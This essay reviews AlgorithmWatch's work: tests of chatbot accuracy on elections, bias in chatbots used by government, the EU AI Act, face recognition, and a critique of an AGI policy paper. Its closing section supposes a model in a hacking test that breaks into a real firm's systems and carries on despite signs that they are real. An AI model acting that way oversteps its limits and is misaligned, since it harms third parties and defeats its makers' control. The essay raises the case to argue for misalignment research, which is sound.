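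This inference is wrong. In Rice's theorem, a program's "semantic" properties concern which outputs it gives for which inputs, not the meaning of German or French sentences. The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but a particular program can still answer some questions correctly. A few lines of code that store the date of the Hessian election and print it on request will be right every time. The theorem also gives no error rate, since it holds equally for a chatbot that is wrong in 31% of its answers and for one that is wrong once in a million.

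Other proofs come closer to what the researchers needed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that for any collection of models that can be listed one after another, there is a task on which each model errs on infinitely many inputs. The proof constructs this task by going down the list and flipping the models' answers. But an infinite set of inputs can still be extremely rare. Questions more than a million words long form an infinite set, and no voter will ask one. Suzuki and He (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good training data, the probability of an error can become negligible even though the model still errs on infinitely many inputs. This does not mean that any actual chatbot has such data, and the facts about elections change with every vote.

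AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics made a better argument in the same passage. Language models tend to repeat what is common in their training data, so they do worse on subjects that rarely appear there. This would explain why Bing Chat kept naming famous politicians who were not standing. It also gives reason to expect errors about obscure candidates, though the size of the problem depends on the model and the search engine.

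### The 2024 test

AlgorithmWatch ran a larger test before the 2024 state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg, with technical help from CASM Technology. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) describes the first round, in which 512 prompts produced 107,021 answers between 29 July and 12 August. The team tested Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

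Google objected that AlgorithmWatch had accessed Gemini through its application programming interface (API), which is meant for software developers, while voters use the app or website. Google said that Gemini blocked election questions there as intended, and that the bad answers could not be reproduced. In its final report of December 2024, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, AlgorithmWatch agreed that the Gemini chatbot was "extremely effective" at blocking such questions and that ordinary users should not encounter the errors. It still wanted to know why Google did not apply the same safeguard to the API, since other companies can build products on it.

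By the end of September the team had used 817 prompts and collected 598,717 answers. Through the API, 45% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third. The figures were about 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4o. These differences are further evidence against a fixed mathematical error rate. The team could question Copilot through the chatbot itself, and when it did answer, only about 5 to 10% of its answers had clear factual errors. A year earlier, Bing Chat had been wrong in half its straight answers, though the questions and coding were different.

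Copilot also answered far less often, blocking about 35% of questions in August and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch reported its first findings to the companies. AlgorithmWatch took credit for the change. The timing supports this, but Microsoft had said it was monitoring the elections anyway. Copilot blocked about 80% of questions about election procedures but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates, where an invented scandal would do the most damage. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch had complained that a chatbot unable to name the candidates was of little use. Now it wanted chatbots to send voters to reliable pages written by people, without summarising them.

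Microsoft also supplied some usage data, which showed a few thousand queries probably related to the elections in the four days around each vote. It was unclear whether people were deciding how to vote or looking up the results.

### How chatbots did in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since replaced the models in these tests, so the error rates from 2023 and 2024 no longer describe what voters see. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six free default models in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten American states. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, and about 12% were outdated or wrong. Refusals had almost disappeared. The nearest comparison is the 2023 study's English answers, of which 52% were accurate, 28% evasive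 and 20% wrong. The questions and elections differ, so the comparison is rough, but chatbots now seem to answer more questions and make fewer errors.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. Every model did worse in Spanish, where only 55% of all answers were accurate and complete. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, which probably made the test harder than average, and they asked each question only once. They also tested five of the six models through APIs, so Google's 2024 objection applies here too.

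Other tests give different rates because they ask different things and count errors differently:

- Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, present a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products before the American midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude was wrong in about one such answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. Their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, disputed parts of the findings.
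- Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports.
- In two rounds of tests in late 2025 and early 2026, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy had improved, but that chatbots did not consistently send voters to official state websites.

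More voters are now asking for advice as well as facts. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026. Researchers in Denmark found that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The 2023 study lacked evidence on how chatbots affect voters, but some is now emerging. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, cites an experiment with almost 77,000 people in which talking to chatbots shifted political attitudes. In that experiment, answers containing more information were not necessarily more accurate.

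### Chatbots in government

AlgorithmWatch has since turned to government ministers' use of chatbots. For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, published in April 2026, Marsh and Michele Loi filed freedom of information requests for the prompts German ministers had given chatbots. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role. Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

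Since they could not get real prompts, Marsh and Loi wrote some like those they expected officials to use. In one test, a policy analyst asked for help answering questions about the evidence on AI regulation from two politicians' offices, one from the centre-left SPD and one from the centre-right CDU. The model's answer for the SPD office described the evidence as favouring strong regulation, while its answer for the CDU office described it as favouring caution, both with "medium" confidence. AlgorithmWatch presents this as the effect of switching the politician, but the two emails also stated opposite concerns about regulation, so the answers may simply have followed the view in each email.

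A second test was cleaner because it changed only the source of an argument. A model rated a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would make that case. A human reader might instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent. AlgorithmWatch says that these tests were small, that other prompts showed no such effect and that it cannot tell how often the problem occurs.

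Checking facts would not catch this kind of slant, because every sentence in an answer could be true. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh therefore wrote guidelines for politicians and officials. The German version of July 2026 has three principles and seven steps. One principle that AlgorithmWatch sketched in April would require officials to show how they challenged or accepted a chatbot's choices. If they did so in writing, they would also create the records that AlgorithmWatch's information requests had failed to obtain.

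## The campaign on the EU AI Act: biometric surveillance, general-purpose AI and the 2026 changes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in spring 2021. AlgorithmWatch spent the next three years lobbying to strengthen it, together with European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups. More recently it has tried to stop the EU from weakening the law.

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work and in schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of some other systems only have to be transparent, for example by making clear that a chatbot is a machine. Most systems are subject to no duties under the Act. A separate chapter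 covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing or migration. It can also count as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a toy, lift or medical device.

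### Face recognition in public places

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. A live system immediately compares everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. Retrospective identification works on recordings or photographs, which police may search hours or years later. The Act defines live identification as happening "without a significant delay" but does not specify how long that is, so the boundary between the two is vague.

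AlgorithmWatch wanted a ban on both live face recognition and its use on old recordings. *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) sets out its reasons. If police can work out from old recordings whom someone met over months or years, a journalist's source can no longer count on staying anonymous, and people may stay away from demonstrations. Live systems also raise false alarms. In a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the software wrongly flagged about one person in 200, or some 600 a day. If ten wanted people had walked through in a day and the software had caught them all, police would still have had 60 false alarms for each real one. But that trial ended in 2018, and face recognition has improved greatly since. More accurate software raises fewer false alarms but makes people easier to track, so tracking is the stronger reason for a ban.

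Governments wanted police to be able to look for suspects, missing people and terrorists. Even a search for one kidnapped child means scanning every face that passes the camera. Governments accept that intrusion if the search is important enough, but AlgorithmWatch considers it disproportionate in every case, so limiting the purpose does not settle the disagreement.

In its position of 14 June 2023, the European Parliament backed a complete ban on live identification in public places. It would have allowed retrospective identification only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. Member states' governments resisted in the final talks, which took 36 hours that December. Partway through, AlgorithmWatch published a press release, *AI Act drama*, accusing governments of putting extreme pressure on sleep-deprived members of Parliament.

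Parliament gave up much of its position. The final text bans live identification by police in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use. The Act classes retrospective identification as high-risk rather than banning it, and requires authorisation for some police searches.

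In April 2024 AlgorithmWatch and its coalition partners complained in a joint statement, *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, that the Act would legalise some live face recognition for the first time in the EU. The complaint is overstated, because the Act itself gives police no new powers and no earlier EU law had specifically banned the practice. But the Act's list of exceptions does give governments a model for national laws.

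### Police face search in Germany

Germany's governing parties, the CDU, CSU and SPD, agreed in May 2025 to let security agencies match faces against publicly accessible internet data. Police could then search the web for a suspect's face using a picture. The AI Act bans untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build face recognition databases, with no exception for police. AlgorithmWatch therefore commissioned a technical opinion from the information scientist Dirk Lewandowski on whether such a search could work without a database.

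Lewandowski (2025), in *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, examined whether police need a database for biometric matching. According to heise online's *Study*, the paper concluded that police could do such matching only unlawfully. They would need a database because face search software turns each picture into a string of numbers in advance and compares the suspect's numbers with the stored ones. Without one, police would have to download and analyse an enormous number of pictures again for every search. The legal conclusion still depends on the word "untargeted" in the ban. If police searched only the accounts of a suspect's friends, they would not need everyone's faces, and the ban might not apply.

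The cabinet went ahead with three bills in 2026. According to heise online's *Digital dragnet search*, the government promised not to build a permanent image database, ruled out live searches through public webcams and required a judge's order, whereas an earlier draft would have let a prosecutor decide. Officers currently often search social networks by hand, and the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said it would be negligent to deny them better tools. Even without a permanent database, the plans still conflict with EU law, because the AI Act's ban has no exemption for temporary ones. Critics expect police to turn to companies such as Clearview AI or PimEyes, which have already scraped the web.

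In an April statement on the package, AlgorithmWatch (2026) added a constitutional argument, pointing out that Germany's Constitutional Court had set strict conditions for the automated scanning of number plates, which are far less sensitive than faces. Its petition grew from 50,000 signatures in October 2025 to more than 167,000 by the first reading in July 2026 (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). For the handover, AlgorithmWatch had a papier-mâché interior minister jump out of a cardboard box beside a giant surveillance camera.

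Experts' views on the bills at a parliamentary hearing on 21 September ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026) led with the experts who called the bills unconstitutional.

A separate bill on the federal police uses the exceptions that AlgorithmWatch had failed to keep out of the AI Act. The Bundestag backed live face recognition for the force in July, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The bill came up for its final roll-call vote on 25 September (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026).

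### General-purpose AI and "mandatory self-regulation"

The Commission had drafted the Act before ChatGPT appeared, so Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. AlgorithmWatch and the University of Amsterdam held a workshop on the subject in July 2023. The resulting brief, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), argued that the company that trains a model and the company that uses it in a product should share responsibility. With Bing Chat, for example, these were OpenAI and Microsoft.

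The brief made these main demands:

- Both companies should assess their systems' effects on fundamental rights, workers and the environment throughout the systems' life, publish the results and submit to independent audits.
- Researchers and civil society groups should get access to data, as under the Digital Services Act.
- People affected should be able to get an explanation, speak to a human, object to the system's use and sue collectively. If they plausibly alleged harm, the company would have to prove that it had done all it reasonably could to prevent it.
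- Model makers should not be able to escape their duties merely by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, as the Council's draft allowed.

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper taking the opposite position. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Companies would publish technical data sheets on their models, with intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology. This is partly right, since the same model can write a birthday poem or screen tenants. But a small firm that builds on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or repair a fault that arose in training, so regulating only applications would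 give such firms duties they cannot carry out.

AlgorithmWatch replied two days later with *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). It called the three governments reckless for being willing to let the talks collapse, and presumed that they wanted to protect the AI companies Aleph Alpha, from Germany, and Mistral, from France. But most of the article attacked a compromise proposed by Spain, which then chaired the Council. Spain wanted strict duties only for "high-impact" models, meaning those with far above-average capability and a great deal of training data.

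AlgorithmWatch objected that these criteria were vague and described the model rather than its effects on society. It added that a large model might be safer than an average one, and that companies could still use their terms of service to pass responsibility on. It also objected that the duty to monitor systemic risks would apply only to more powerful future models, although the misuse of personal data and the exploitation of data workers were already happening.

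Regulators need a test they can apply before a model's release, when nobody yet knows its effects, and they can measure computing power and capability at that point, although an average model can also do harm in the wrong hands. The final Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. It also lets the Commission designate other models, using criteria that include how many people use them, which partly answers the objection.

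Makers of general-purpose models must have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. They must also document the model and inform the firms that build on it, unless it is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. If a model poses a systemic risk, its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. The three governments did not get self-regulation, though companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. In AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal*, Spielkamp welcomed the duties but called them minimal. The Act does not reverse the burden of proof or give researchers a right to data, both of which his organisation had wanted.

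### The coalition's demands and the final law

The joint statement of April 2024 went through the coalition's demands one by one:

| Demand | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ban live identification in public | Partial ban, with exceptions for police |
| Ban retrospective identification | No ban |
| Make users of high-risk systems register them publicly | Public authorities must register, private firms need not; police and migration entries stay secret |
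| Require fundamental rights impact assessments | Required, but with no explicit duty to prevent the harms listed or to consult those affected |
| Give affected people rights | They can complain and ask for an explanation, but organisations cannot complain for them |
| Apply the same rules to exported systems | No; firms may export systems that the EU bans at home |
| Disclose AI's use of energy | Makers of general-purpose models must document it, except for some open-source models |

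The coalition did better on transparency and paperwork than on limits to state power. It also lost an argument over who decides whether a system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even if it is used in a listed area such as hiring. The provider then avoids the high-risk duties, but must record its reasons and enter the system in the EU's public database.

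### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would delay and change the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. It moves the start of the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also removes machinery from the Act's ordinary high-risk regime, and the Commission must write similar requirements into the separate law on machines.

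The Commission had also wanted to drop the registration duty for providers that rely on Article 6(3). Parliament and the Council kept it, but those providers no longer have to state publicly why they consider themselves exempt or which countries they sell the system in. An outsider can therefore see that a company has exempted its hiring software, but not the reasoning a critic would need to check.

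The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) said the delay would help ensure that technical standards were ready before the rules applied. A company that follows such standards can presume that it complies with the law. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gave legal certainty and competitiveness as further reasons for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

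AlgorithmWatch and eight other organisations called on Parliament to reject the whole package. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they argued that the Commission should have supplied guidance and resources instead of reopening the law, and that industry would treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. They also warned that companies would rush to sell systems before the new deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) supports this warning. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

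Late standards are a good reason for a delay, but not for cutting back the public database. Because the new dates are fixed, the case for another delay may return if the standards are not ready by December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side, as a cosmetic change that delays an overly demanding law without making it less demanding.

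Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The law has been in force since 27 July. The older bans and the duties for general-purpose models already apply. A ban on "nudify" apps also took effect on 2 December 2026. AlgorithmWatch had been tracking these apps, but the paper it signed criticised the ban as rushed and possibly too broad, because it might affect consensual adult content or general-purpose systems that others misuse.

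The delay also affects the dispute about face recognition. Retrospective identification is an Annex III use, so the Act's safeguards for it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The paper against centring policy on AGI

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human-level abilities. They wrote that they take long-term risks seriously but that AGI should not dominate policy. This was a softer line than the 2019 report's dismissal of superintelligence. They mainly criticise effective altruism, which tries to do the most good on the basis of evidence and calculation, and longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

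They first object to determinism, arguing that people who treat AGI as inevitable ask how to make it safe but forget to ask whether anyone should build it. This is a fair criticism of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. It does not fit Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the paper cites as a pessimistic determinist for an essay that calls for shutting AI development down. He would have little reason to call for that if he thought AGI was inevitable.

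The next objection is false precision. Longtermists multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. If the future could hold ten trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 100 billion lives. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities are only experts' opinions about something that has never happened. That is a good reason not to let such a calculation decide everything. But the worry about AI does not depend on future generations, since a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Governments also have to guess, because doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small. Müller and Spielkamp are also guessing when they call the erosion of rights and democracy a "comparably plausible" route to the collapse of civilisation, and they offer no data for it.

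Their third objection is that longtermism only looks neutral. Everybody opposes extinction, but adding up lives favours a morality based on total benefit over one in which no total can outweigh a person's rights. I think the objection is right about adding up lives.

Believing in rights is not a reason to worry less about AI, because companies also violate rights when they expose everyone to a risk of death without their consent.

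The obvious reply to the paper is that governments can deal with present harms and loss of control together. Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but say this fails when longtermists rank extinction above everything else. Regulators do not have to adopt that ranking. The code of practice for general-purpose AI lists both loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks for the same companies to assess. The two problems still compete to some extent for limited money and attention, but that is a reason to debate how to divide those resources, rather than to treat one of the problems as a distraction.

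A hypothetical case lends some support to both the paper and this reply. Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into computers. It tells the model that the targets are simulated, but a configuration error has connected the test to the internet, and the model breaks into a real firm's systems. The harm would be clear without a theory of AGI or a calculation of effects on future generations, and the configuration error would raise ordinary questions about who is responsible.

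But suppose the model had also seen signs that the systems were real and carried on anyway. A better configuration would have prevented the break-in without correcting that tendency. In a footnote, Müller and Spielkamp cite OpenAI's advertisements for researchers on misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) while complaining that AI companies spend heavily on "more speculative scenarios". The company in this example would need misalignment research to find out why its model had not stopped.
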